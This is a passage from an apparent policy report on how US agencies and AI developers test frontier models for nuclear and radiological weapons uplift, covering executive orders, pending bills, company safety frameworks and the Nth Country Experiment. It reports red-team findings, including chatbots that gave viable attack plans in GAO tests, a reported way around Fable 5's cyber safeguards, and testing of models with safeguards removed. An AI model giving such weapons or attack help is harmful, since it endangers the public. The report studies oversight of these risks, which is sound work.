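Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It sets up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". These organisations get a model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and the public may get it later.

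Trump had refused to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier because he worried it would stifle innovation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found only one substantive difference between the two texts, the draft's allowance of 90 days of access.

The framework applies only to "covered frontier models". To determine which models those are, agencies had until 1 August 2026 to create a classified process for measuring a model's cyber abilities and set a threshold. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) lead this work, and the director of NSA decides which models cross that threshold. The order requires the lead agencies to consult NIST and several White House officials. It doesn't mention the Energy Department, but a reference to "other agencies, as appropriate" would allow the department to take part.

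The criterion doesn't include nuclear knowledge, so a model that was excellent at weapon physics but mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the framework. But the strongest general models are often strong at both, so the framework would probably include many of the models that NNSA cares about. NNSA might still be unable to use them, because the order allows conditions on how the government uses a model. A company could reasonably insist that only the cyber testers use a model it lent for cyber testing.

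Even if NNSA got a model on the first day, it would have about as much time as Biden's memorandum had allowed for an initial evaluation. That would leave little time to follow up on a worrying answer or to repeat the evaluation on a version with further training. The draft's 90 days would have suited nuclear testing much better.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. TechTarget doubts that the framework will be entirely voluntary in practice, particularly for companies that work with federal agencies or are bidding for government contracts. Such companies may find it hard to refuse a request from a customer as large as the Pentagon.

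### CAISI's agreements and the September accord

The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, works more directly with the companies, through signed agreements. NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in August 2024, and CAISI has renegotiated those agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

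The announcement does not mention nuclear testing or the Energy Department, but the arrangements could help NNSA a good deal. They support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which is useful because a weapons specialist learns little about a model's knowledge if it refuses every dangerous question. Commerce also negotiates access on the Energy Department's behalf.

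NIST says the new terms reflect America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan lists nuclear and radiological weapons among the dangers that the most powerful models may create. It recommends that CAISI lead national-security evaluations, working with developers and with other agencies that have relevant expertise. Unlike Biden's memorandum, it makes no exception for nuclear risk. But the plan only makes recommendations, so it binds no company, and it does not formally take the nuclear lead away from the Energy Department.

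The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. It concerns the companies' internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards. For nuclear risk, an auditor without security clearances would be no better able than the company to judge whether a model's answer is correct.

### Existing powers to stop a model

The closest the government has publicly come to stopping a model was in June 2026, and the reported reason was unrelated to nuclear weapons. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed any licensing, Anthropic announced that it was disabling two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a government directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the directive. According to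 CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, it required Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, but did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to make sure that it complied.

The Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of those powers for this purpose. Anthropic says the government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks.

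Officials can therefore sometimes use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose to achieve much of the effect of a ban. A serious nuclear finding could in principle lead to a similar order, but NNSA would have to persuade the Commerce Department to issue it.

The government could also go to court under the Atomic Energy Act. It used the Act in 1979 to get an injunction against *The Progressive*, and it might try the same against a developer whose model gave out Restricted Data. A judge would then have to decide whether releasing a model counts as disclosing every secret it can produce, which is harder than deciding whether printing an article discloses the secrets in it. The Act would be of little use if the model gave only ordinary engineering advice that the government had declassified decades ago.

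### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Members of Congress have tried to give the Energy Department a firmer role. The earlier attempt, the Department of Energy AI Act of July 2024, would have required the department to evaluate AI risks and provided $2.4 billion a year for five years for a wider AI programme. *Department of Energy AI Act*, the bill's entry in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, lists it as defunct and as applying mainly to the government rather than to companies.

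On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that would require developers to join a testing programme. The Energy Secretary would have 90 days to set it up. The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its duties would apply to a developer once it takes steps to begin training. On request, the developer would have to hand over whatever the programme needs, which can include the system's code, training data and weights. Without the bill, NNSA has to negotiate for them.

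Nobody could release a covered system, even as a free download, without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no maximum.

The bill does not, however, let the Secretary block a release because of a bad test result. A company complies by taking part and supplying what the department asks for. It then receives a formal report on the risks, and the programme develops recommendations for containing and reducing them, but the company may release the model anyway. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says the bill would force developers to submit models for testing before putting them on the market. That is broadly right, but the bill does not specify how long a company must wait or require the department to finish its tests first. The Secretary could perhaps argue that a company has not "participated"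 until the tests are over.

The bill does not mention nuclear weapons. The programme would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, deception by the AI system, threats to critical infrastructure and the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns a system into a weapon. Help with a nuclear weapon would fit the last of these. The list also includes significant harm to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets, subjects in which the weapons laboratories have no special knowledge. The department's advantage is its classified facilities, since the bill requires "standardized and classified" testing by red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers.

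The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, possibly including licences, within 360 days of the bill becoming law. The programme would also have to develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and could escape human control.

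### Arguments over compulsory testing

*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, argues that the risks of new models are growing "unchecked and underreported" and that developers should have to give the department information before deployment. According to the bill, Congress also needs test data before it can regulate sensibly. Another argument for mandatory testing for nuclear risk is that voluntary testing misses the companies that refuse. Developers that have weak safeguards or suspect their models will do badly have the most reason to refuse, and theirs are the models NNSA most needs to test.

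Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) criticizes the bill for providing no new money. This is a serious problem for nuclear testing because the department would need people with clearances who understand both weapons and AI, and many of them already work on maintaining the stockpile. The same review calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. The sponsors might not mind, since they ask the Secretary to recommend a permanent system, but this will worry anyone who thinks regulation would slow American companies down. FedScoop contrasted the proposal with Trump's move away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety, and Trump's June 2026 order rejects "overly burdensome regulation".

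The size threshold is also a poor guide to nuclear danger. A smaller model trained further on specialist material might provide more information about one step in making a weapon than a much larger general model. The Secretary could propose a better definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law.

Collecting weights from every leading developer would also create an attractive target for spies. The department has long experience guarding secrets, but a company might still prefer to keep its most valuable property out of government buildings.

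### The bill's prospects and its rivals

As of June 2026, the Senate had not acted on the bill since referring it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. In mid-September, Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on "their AI bill", but this may have meant a different bill, since they have sponsored several together. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that by the end of the month Hawley was arguing for a different law, one that would make companies liable for harm their AI agents cause.

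At about the same time, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's gravest dangers before the November elections. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also has competitors. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covers a proposal from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports on talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy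 Klobuchar.

| Proposal | What companies would have to do | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Join the Energy Department's programme and hand over materials on request | Nobody, if the company complies |
| Frontier Act | Undergo audits and assessments that depend on the company's revenue and resources | The Commerce Secretary, if a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
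| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep a working means of suspending or shutting down advanced systems | Homeland Security, in certain emergencies |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Show on request that they take reasonable care, and accept government auditors | The government, with a role for federal courts; details unsettled in September 2026 |

Every proposal that includes a power to stop a model either gives that power to someone other than the Energy Department or leaves open who would hold it. If one of them passed, NNSA would supply evidence for another department's decision. This has some merit because the experts could concentrate on the test while somebody else weighed the commercial and political consequences. But the other department would need enough staff with security clearances to understand the evidence.

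Trump may not sign any of them. Reuters reported in September 2026 that he considered the government's existing powers adequate.

### A tester that is also a customer

If NNSA found something alarming in a commercial model that other parts of the Energy Department used every day, the result could embarrass colleagues who had chosen the model, disrupt their work and upset a company whose cooperation the department needs for its next test. Before the dispute with Anthropic in 2026, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Los Alamos hosts commercial models on its classified supercomputer.

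The department also promotes AI. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since updated) presents the Genesis Mission as a defining moment in American history. According to Fox News, the order that launched the mission in November 2025 directs the department and its laboratories to work with private companies and share federal data, supercomputers and scientific facilities with them. NSPM-11 extends the mission to national security.

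NNSA takes part as well. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that it developed with AI, powerful computers and 3D printing, in less time and at lower cost. Officials who announce successes with AI may find it awkward to announce its dangers. None of this shows that anyone has softened a test result, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone has.

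The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974. Regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while the weapons work and much of the energy research eventually went to the Energy Department. Congress could separate AI testing from AI promotion in the same way. For nuclear risk, though, a new testing body would have to borrow experts from the weapons laboratories, which would still be using the models.

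Those who favour partnership reply that nobody can test a model properly without its developer's help. NNSA needs the weights, or at least a version without the usual safeguards, and engineers who can explain how the model works. Anthropic argues that such partnerships combine the complementary strengths of industry and government, and offers its work with NNSA as a blueprint for other developers. The argument is sound as far as access is concerned, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in making it. Laboratories that use a model every day may also discover its failures sooner than an outside inspector would. NNSA has a strong reason of its own to report a danger, because stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is part of its job.

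The government can do some testing without permission. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without the developers' knowledge, and it published the results that November. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that all four gave information someone could use in an attack with explosives or on the electrical grid, and that outside experts judged the plans viable.

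The tests did not cover nuclear weapons, and NNSA could use only part of the method. Its experts could ask a public chatbot unclassified questions, but a question containing Restricted Data would disclose secrets to the company that runs the chatbot. They could ask such questions of open-weight models on a classified computer. NNSA cannot test a company's unreleased model unless the company agrees.

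Another remedy would be to let more people check the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" when they could have verifiable evidence. For NNSA, this would mean giving a second group of cleared experts, from outside the department's AI programmes, access to the tests. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill similarly calls for independent assessments in classified settings, but only "to the extent feasible".

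### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, a dispute over military contracts put NNSA's best-known testing partnership, with Anthropic, in doubt. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop these conditions, Trump told most agencies to stop using its technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, PBS reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". The government's central purchasing agency then ended the agreement through which national laboratories and others had been getting Claude, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*.

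Anthropic and NNSA had announced their joint nuclear classifier only the previous August. A week after Trump's announcement, Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The spokesperson did not exempt the safety work, so the dispute put that work under review too, but the department has not since said publicly whether the review stopped it, paused it or left it alone.

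Some signs suggest that the administration distinguishes between buying a company's model and testing it. When CAISI announced its new agreements in May 2026, more than two months after the ban, it still counted its renegotiated agreement with Anthropic among the partnerships it was building on. In June, NSPM-11 directed agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or restrict an AI system that the military depends on. However, agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, such as for "test and evaluation arrangements". They must report each exception to the White House in writing within 30 days.

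Those provisions came too late to protect NNSA's work in February, and they leave the decision to the head of each agency. The dispute was not about how well Claude's nuclear safeguards worked. If the government stops testing a company's models whenever it stops buying them, it stops learning what they can do while the public still uses them.

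## What counts as nuclear weapons uplift from an AI model

Biden's 2024 memorandum told NNSA to test whether models could "generate or exacerbate" nuclear risks. It did not specify how much help counts, or help to whom. A tester needs a tighter definition, and the usual one compares two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best other sources)

Everything else has to stay the same with and without the model, including the person or group, their skills and money, the task and the deadline. Changing any of these can greatly change the measured uplift.

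In October 2024 Anthropic chose to test uplift for people with basic scientific training, funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the policy as comparing what they could achieve with full access to a model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. That is a reasonable test for some biological weapons. For nuclear weapons it would almost always show uplift near zero, because such people would almost certainly fail within a year with or without the model. The test would not measure how much the model could help a government with ten years and a physics institute.

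The baseline for comparison also needs a fixed date. If testers compare each new model only with the previous one, each increase in uplift may look small even as the total becomes large. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore uses a baseline without any generative AI. A developer may still want to know how much its model adds when similar models already exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives both kinds of assessment.

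OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a definition specific to nuclear weapons. It covers help that makes a nuclear threat possible or significantly speeds up its development or someone's access to it, provided the work stays undetected. Speed matters because a determined state may eventually succeed with or without AI help. If a model cuts the state's programme from eight years to five, the chance of eventual success hardly changes, but the chance of success within five years rises a great deal. For radiological devices, which need separate tests, OpenAI mentions only help that makes the threat possible.

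### Recall, reasoning, project help and outcome

Most tests measure something easier to measure than uplift, and testers then infer uplift from the results. A nuclear test might measure four different things.

Recall of facts is the easiest to test, because software can put thousands of short questions to a model and mark the answers automatically. A high score shows that the model can reproduce the facts, but not that they were hard to find elsewhere. The test also supplies the questions, and a person who doesn't know what to ask gets little from a model that could have answered. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren gave Howard Morland credit for knowing what to ask.

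Reasoning about a specialist problem is harder than recall. The model might have to find the mistake in a calculation, or explain why a measurement came out wrong, when no source contains the answer. A good score on recall does not establish this ability, because a model can recite a formula correctly and still apply it where it does not hold. In a test of reasoning, though, the examiner has already chosen the problem, stated it clearly and supplied the data, while in real work people may spend months finding out which problem they have.

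A model helps with a whole project if a team gets further with it than without it. Success on single problems does not guarantee this, because errors accumulate. If a project has 20 steps that all depend on one another, and the model is right 95% of the time at each, the chance that every step is right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance is higher if the team checks its work, but checking requires some of the knowledge the team hoped to get from the model. In biology, researchers can test people on real laboratory tasks, and OpenAI lists such studies among the evidence it may gather. Researchers cannot give volunteers plutonium, so a nuclear trial has to be limited to the stages that people can do on paper.

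The outcome that governments care about is a change in the chance that someone actually builds a weapon. It depends on several things at once:

P(weapon) = P(attempt) × P(material) × P(workable design) × P(building it without being stopped)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises the chance of a workable design from 50% to 90%, and that anyone who has the material and a workable design will build the weapon. For a small group with a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the material, the chance of building a weapon rises from 5 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. For a state that already has the material, it rises from 50% to 90%. The model would get the same score on any physics test in both cases.

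A tester cannot work out these numbers from the model alone. She also needs to know who is trying to build a nuclear weapon, what they already have and what obstacles they face. Most of that is intelligence information, which Biden's memorandum allowed NNSA to use.

Low scores don't rule out uplift either. A model that does badly on obscure facts about weapons might still be very useful to a weapons project, for instance by writing software or organising the work of 50 engineers.

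### The argument from material

Many people who think AI adds little nuclear risk have an argument like this in mind:

1. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special nuclear material.
2. Producing the material takes large, expensive facilities that are hard to hide.
3. Anyone who can't produce it will also find it very hard to steal or buy.
4. A model supplies text, and text can't replace the material.
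5. Therefore a model adds very little to the chance that anyone builds a weapon.

Fissile material is the substance that sustains a nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, still considers access to this material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

Good evidence supports the second as well. When Livermore costed a small weapons programme in the 1960s, it found that producing the plutonium would be the major expense. It estimated that the plant would cost about $60 million to build, in 1960s dollars, and $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. A programme of that size needs buildings, fuel and a payroll, all of which other governments look for.

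People often leave out the third premise, that a terrorist group cannot get material a government has already made. The argument needs it because a group with that material would not have to produce any. The premise depends on guards, locks and honest bookkeeping in every country that holds a stock, so it is less certain than the laws of physics and could become false.

The argument is weakest in the step from the fourth premise to the conclusion. Text might help somebody produce, buy or hide plutonium, so the conclusion follows only if lack of information is not what stops them. This is probably true of a small group, because good advice does not give it a factory, several hundred employees and years without interruption. It is less clearly true of a government that has the money and the people but keeps running into technical trouble.

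OpenAI uses a version of this argument, naming fissile material and specialised equipment among the physical barriers. It adds that the expertise needed to make a working weapon is considerable and classified. What a model can explain about weapons hardly matters if lack of material stops everyone. But if expertise is a separate barrier, a model that supplied it would remove that barrier, so testers should want to know whether a model can do so.

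### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore tried to find out how much a lack of expertise would hinder nuclear weapon design. By 1960 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and analysts worried about the "Nth country", meaning any that might come next. In spring 1964, months before China's first test, the laboratory asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a "credible nuclear weapon" from public sources alone.

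The team began with David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn moved to other work at the laboratory in 1966. They had to design a weapon with a militarily significant yield that would, even in small numbers, strengthen a small nation's position abroad. They could read anything in the open literature and get unclassified help with computing, but they had to avoid classified information, even though all three held clearances because of the born-secret rule.

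The managers kept them apart from the rest of the laboratory and communicated with them only in writing. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the final report, said this kept information from leaking through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

The experiment was planned for one year but took three, ending in April 1967 with a hypothetical test of the finished design. According to the National Security Archive, the experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Dobson and Selden considered their design credible without a test explosion, though they saw no way to design a hydrogen bomb without one. They then presented their work to the CIA and other agencies in Washington and at the weapons laboratories. Dobson recalled decades later that they learned the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang" only when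 Frank told them after their last briefing at Livermore.

Outsiders cannot fully check that verdict because the Energy Department has removed the technical conclusions, the bibliography and most of the design from the released reports. Frank confirmed in his briefings that the team had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded, and said that everything else was classified. The Nuclear Museum, however, treats the results as unknown. It mentions a critique by two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, which is now too heavily censored to show how serious their objections were. One surviving objection is that the team picked the approach it found more scientifically appealing, whereas a real government might have wanted quick results.

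The experiment is decent evidence that by the 1960s secrecy alone did not stop good physicists from designing a weapon. It also gives AI testers a rough baseline for what a team can do without a model. Three capable people completed the design in about three years, using a library and a computer less powerful than any modern laptop. A similar team would already have a high chance of success, so a model could not raise that chance greatly, but it could save time. How much that matters depends on how long the country's other steps take. If it needs eight years to produce the fissile material, finishing the design in six months instead of three years would not get it a weapon any sooner.

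But Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The experiment therefore leaves open whether weaker physicists, or people who are not physicists at all, could have succeeded with more help, which a good model might provide.

Judging by the rule about written messages, the managers thought an expert's reaction to a half-formed idea could be very valuable. Unlike a library, a chatbot will comment on as many ideas as a user types in. If its comments were usually right, they might save a team more time than facts would, but if they were often wrong, the team might do better with a library.

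The team's information also may not have been entirely public. A section of the report covers possible security leaks that the physicists came across at the laboratory and in published work, but censors have removed the details.

The experiment covered only reasoning and the paper stages of a project. The physicists did not have to obtain the material, manufacture the parts or keep several hundred people from revealing the project.

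### Objections to the argument from material

If a state already has the material, perhaps because it built a civilian nuclear programme first, the main barrier is gone and help with the remaining work counts for much more. But the experiment suggests that a state able to produce plutonium can also find three good physicists. Its chance of a workable design would already be well over 50%, so it would gain less from a model than the invented numbers above imply.

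The reply is incomplete, however. A model might let a state do the work with fewer people, leaving fewer who could defect or leak information. A government can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, without a company's permission or outside monitoring.

Anthropic took this possibility seriously for a time. In March 2025, it added a policy threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2026).

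Another objection concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by working alongside others who already have it. Frank thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that real understanding was much harder to pass on. The National Security Archive adds that weapon design relies on collective judgement, with senior colleagues reviewing each proposal. If so, a model trained on text should lack most of the knowledge that matters, because nobody wrote it down.

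However, models might make some of this knowledge explicit. People describe practical difficulties in theses, manuals and online forums, and a model can collect these remarks and apply them to the case at hand. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a dangerous level of biological or chemical help as advice similar to talking directly with an expert, good enough for successful troubleshooting. A model could conceivably give similar help with nuclear work. Its advice would be best in ordinary branches of engineering, where many practitioners have published, and worst on work done only inside the weapons laboratories. A model can't recover something by combining texts if none of them mentions it, and some manual skills would still take a person years to learn.

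A model might also help with the parts of a programme that involve no physics. A government with a secret programme has to buy equipment whose export other countries control, and hide its work from inspectors and intelligence services. Much of this is office work, which language models do well. OpenAI's definition allows for this kind of help, since it covers "access to" a nuclear threat and requires the work to remain undetected. A test made up of physics questions would not measure it. Inspectors and intelligence services can use AI too, and they have more data, so it isn't obvious which side gains more.

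AI agents complicate the argument from material, which rests on the assumption that a model only supplies text. An agent can also write and run software, carry out long calculations and correct its own mistakes. It can't supply plutonium, but it could do part of the engineering needed to produce some. Engineers are a large part of the cost of a programme, so if agents could do the work of hundreds of specialists, a poor country might attempt something that only a rich one can manage now.

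Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes close to this. It has a threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams, and names weapons development as one of the fields covered. For now, Anthropic tests for the threshold only in AI research, which it finds easier to assess. In February 2026 it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be far from full automation in such fields and put the risk at "very low". It has released several newer models since then, so that judgement probably no longer reflects what agents can do.

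### How the companies rank the risk

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protections. All three have at some point grouped nuclear weapons with chemical and biological ones, but they now treat them differently.

The first version of OpenAI's framework included nuclear and radiological threats in one of its "tracked" risk categories, as AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* shows. The revision of 15 April 2025 kept biological and chemical threats in a tracked category but moved nuclear and radiological threats to a new group of "research categories", for dangers that OpenAI wants to understand better before setting thresholds.

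OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning people could not already cause it with the tools of about 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

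OpenAI explains the move by first citing the barriers of expertise, material and equipment. It then argues that, because of the resources and legal controls involved, nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". This second reason fits the criterion of measurability best. The move therefore partly reflects limits on what OpenAI can test, and is not a finding that the risk is small. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons, and checks how well they do so. It also plans to prioritize nuclear over radiological research because it expects nuclear harm to be much more severe.

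OpenAI tests each major new model against set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and a model that crosses one needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI has no such threshold for nuclear weapons, but if a model showed a worrying nuclear ability, the company would strengthen its safeguards and consult the US government.

OpenAI wrote its later Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union. The framework sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and lists nuclear and radiological attacks among the risks. But it repeats the reasons given in 2025. It also sorts models into three tiers by how dangerous they are, and the upper two describe only biological and chemical threats, so a model that gave a great deal of nuclear help would have no obvious place above the bottom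 tier.

Anthropic later moved in the same direction. The May 2025 version of its policy still had thresholds for nuclear weapons. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the weapons thresholds in the current version, effective since 8 July 2026, cover only chemical and biological weapons. One concerns known types of weapon in the hands of people with basic technical training. The other concerns new types, developed by a well-funded team, that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A May 2026 revision adjusted this second threshold without restoring nuclear weapons, and the current version has no nuclear successor to the 2025 threshold on state programmes.

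Anthropic's general reason for leaving nuclear weapons out of the policy is to keep it focused on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most. The wording of the policy's threshold for new weapons suggests a more specific reason. The threshold applies to a model that can substitute for scarce human expertise, which Anthropic calls "the primary barrier" to developing such weapons. Few people would call expertise the primary barrier to nuclear weapons, because the main obstacle is getting fissile material. Anthropic has maintained nuclear safeguards outside the policy, including the classifier it built with NNSA.

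In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. The report gives no rating for nuclear weapons because it follows the policy's four categories, so readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic considers the nuclear risk higher or lower than these.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published on 17 April 2026, keeps nuclear weapons under a single critical level that covers all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches that level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company says it chose its risk areas because early research suggested they were the most likely sources of serious harm from future models. Version 3.1 also added a lower level for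 attacks that would do significant but not severe harm, which may fit radiological devices better than nuclear weapons.

However, the definition covers only groups with low or medium resources, which limits its nuclear part. The argument that nuclear material is too hard to obtain is most convincing for these groups. The definition leaves out well-funded states, which might gain the most from engineering help.

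| Company | Document | Place of nuclear weapons | If a model gave serious nuclear help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Research category without thresholds | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Not named in the weapons thresholds | No weapons threshold to trigger a response; the company could still choose to act |
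| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Part of a combined threshold | No release outside the company until an internal body accepts the remaining risk |

A warning from NNSA would have different formal consequences at each company. Google DeepMind's rule is the firmest, but to apply it, the company would need to know how much help its model gave and to whom. NNSA might not be free to share that information.

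## Radiological dispersal devices as a separate test

A radiological dispersal device spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The argument that the material is hard to obtain is much weaker for this device than for a nuclear weapon, because it doesn't need plutonium or enriched uranium. Hospitals, universities and factories around the world keep radioactive sources, usually small sealed capsules, to treat cancer, sterilise instruments and inspect welds. The Congressional Research Service's *Dirty Bombs* explains that a dirty bomb, which spreads the material with an ordinary explosive, is the best-known kind of dispersal device but not the only one.

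NNSA tests AI models for nuclear and radiological risks together, but a test that works well for nuclear weapons would show very little about how much a model could help someone planning a dirty bomb.

### Five threats that involve radiation

A nuclear explosive gets its energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. An improvised nuclear device is a crude nuclear explosive that a group outside government might try to build, probably from stolen material. Building one requires special nuclear material and knowledge of weapon design, so these devices belong in the nuclear test.

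A passive exposure device is a radioactive source that someone places where it will irradiate people. It doesn't spread radioactive material, so the danger ends when somebody removes the source. Sabotage of a nuclear facility would release radioactive material already on the site, so the saboteur doesn't have to acquire any but does have to defeat guards and safety systems.

| Threat | Physical effect | Main harm | Likely actor | Limiting step | Legal status of the key information |
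|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive | Nuclear explosion | Mass death and destruction | Governments | Producing special nuclear material | Design is mostly Restricted Data |
| Improvised nuclear device | Nuclear explosion, perhaps a weak one | Mass death and destruction | A well-organised terrorist group | Getting special nuclear material | Design is mostly Restricted Data |
| Radiological dispersal device | Spread of radioactive material | Contamination, disruption and cost | Lone offenders, extremists and insiders | Getting a radioactive source | Mostly unclassified |
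| Passive exposure device | Radiation from a source that stays intact | Injury to people nearby | Someone with access to a source | Getting a radioactive source | Mostly unclassified |
| Sabotage of a nuclear facility | Release of material already on site | Contamination and evacuation | Insiders or an armed group | Defeating guards and safety systems | Plant technology is mostly public; security plans are not |

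A nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb's, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian radioactive material. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* says that radiation from a nuclear bomb could spread over thousands of square miles, while radiation from a dirty bomb might reach a few blocks or miles. The explosive in most dirty bombs would harm people more than the radiation would.

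The likely attackers are also different. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), the Department of Homeland Security considers lone offenders and violent domestic extremists the most likely people in the United States to seek such a device. The department is especially worried about insiders, employees who already have access to radioactive material. In April 2019, an employee of an Arizona company stole three radioactive sources, intending to release the material in public. NRC officials told GAO that such incidents are rare.

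People planning a dirty bomb face few of the obstacles that hold up a nuclear weapons programme. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Dirty Bombs* says getting the material is harder than building the device, which takes little more expertise than building an ordinary bomb. Medical and industrial staff learn about radioactive sources from open textbooks and safety courses, and very little of what they learn is Restricted Data. A model could therefore fail every question in a test built on Restricted Data and still help someone plan a dirty bomb.

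Some radiological information is not public, including classified intelligence about particular groups, restricted details of how sites guard their radioactive sources, and Sandia's 2019 study of the likely social and economic damage from a dispersal device. A classified facility can therefore help testers choose realistic questions, but they can grade most of the answers without one.

### The accident at Goiânia

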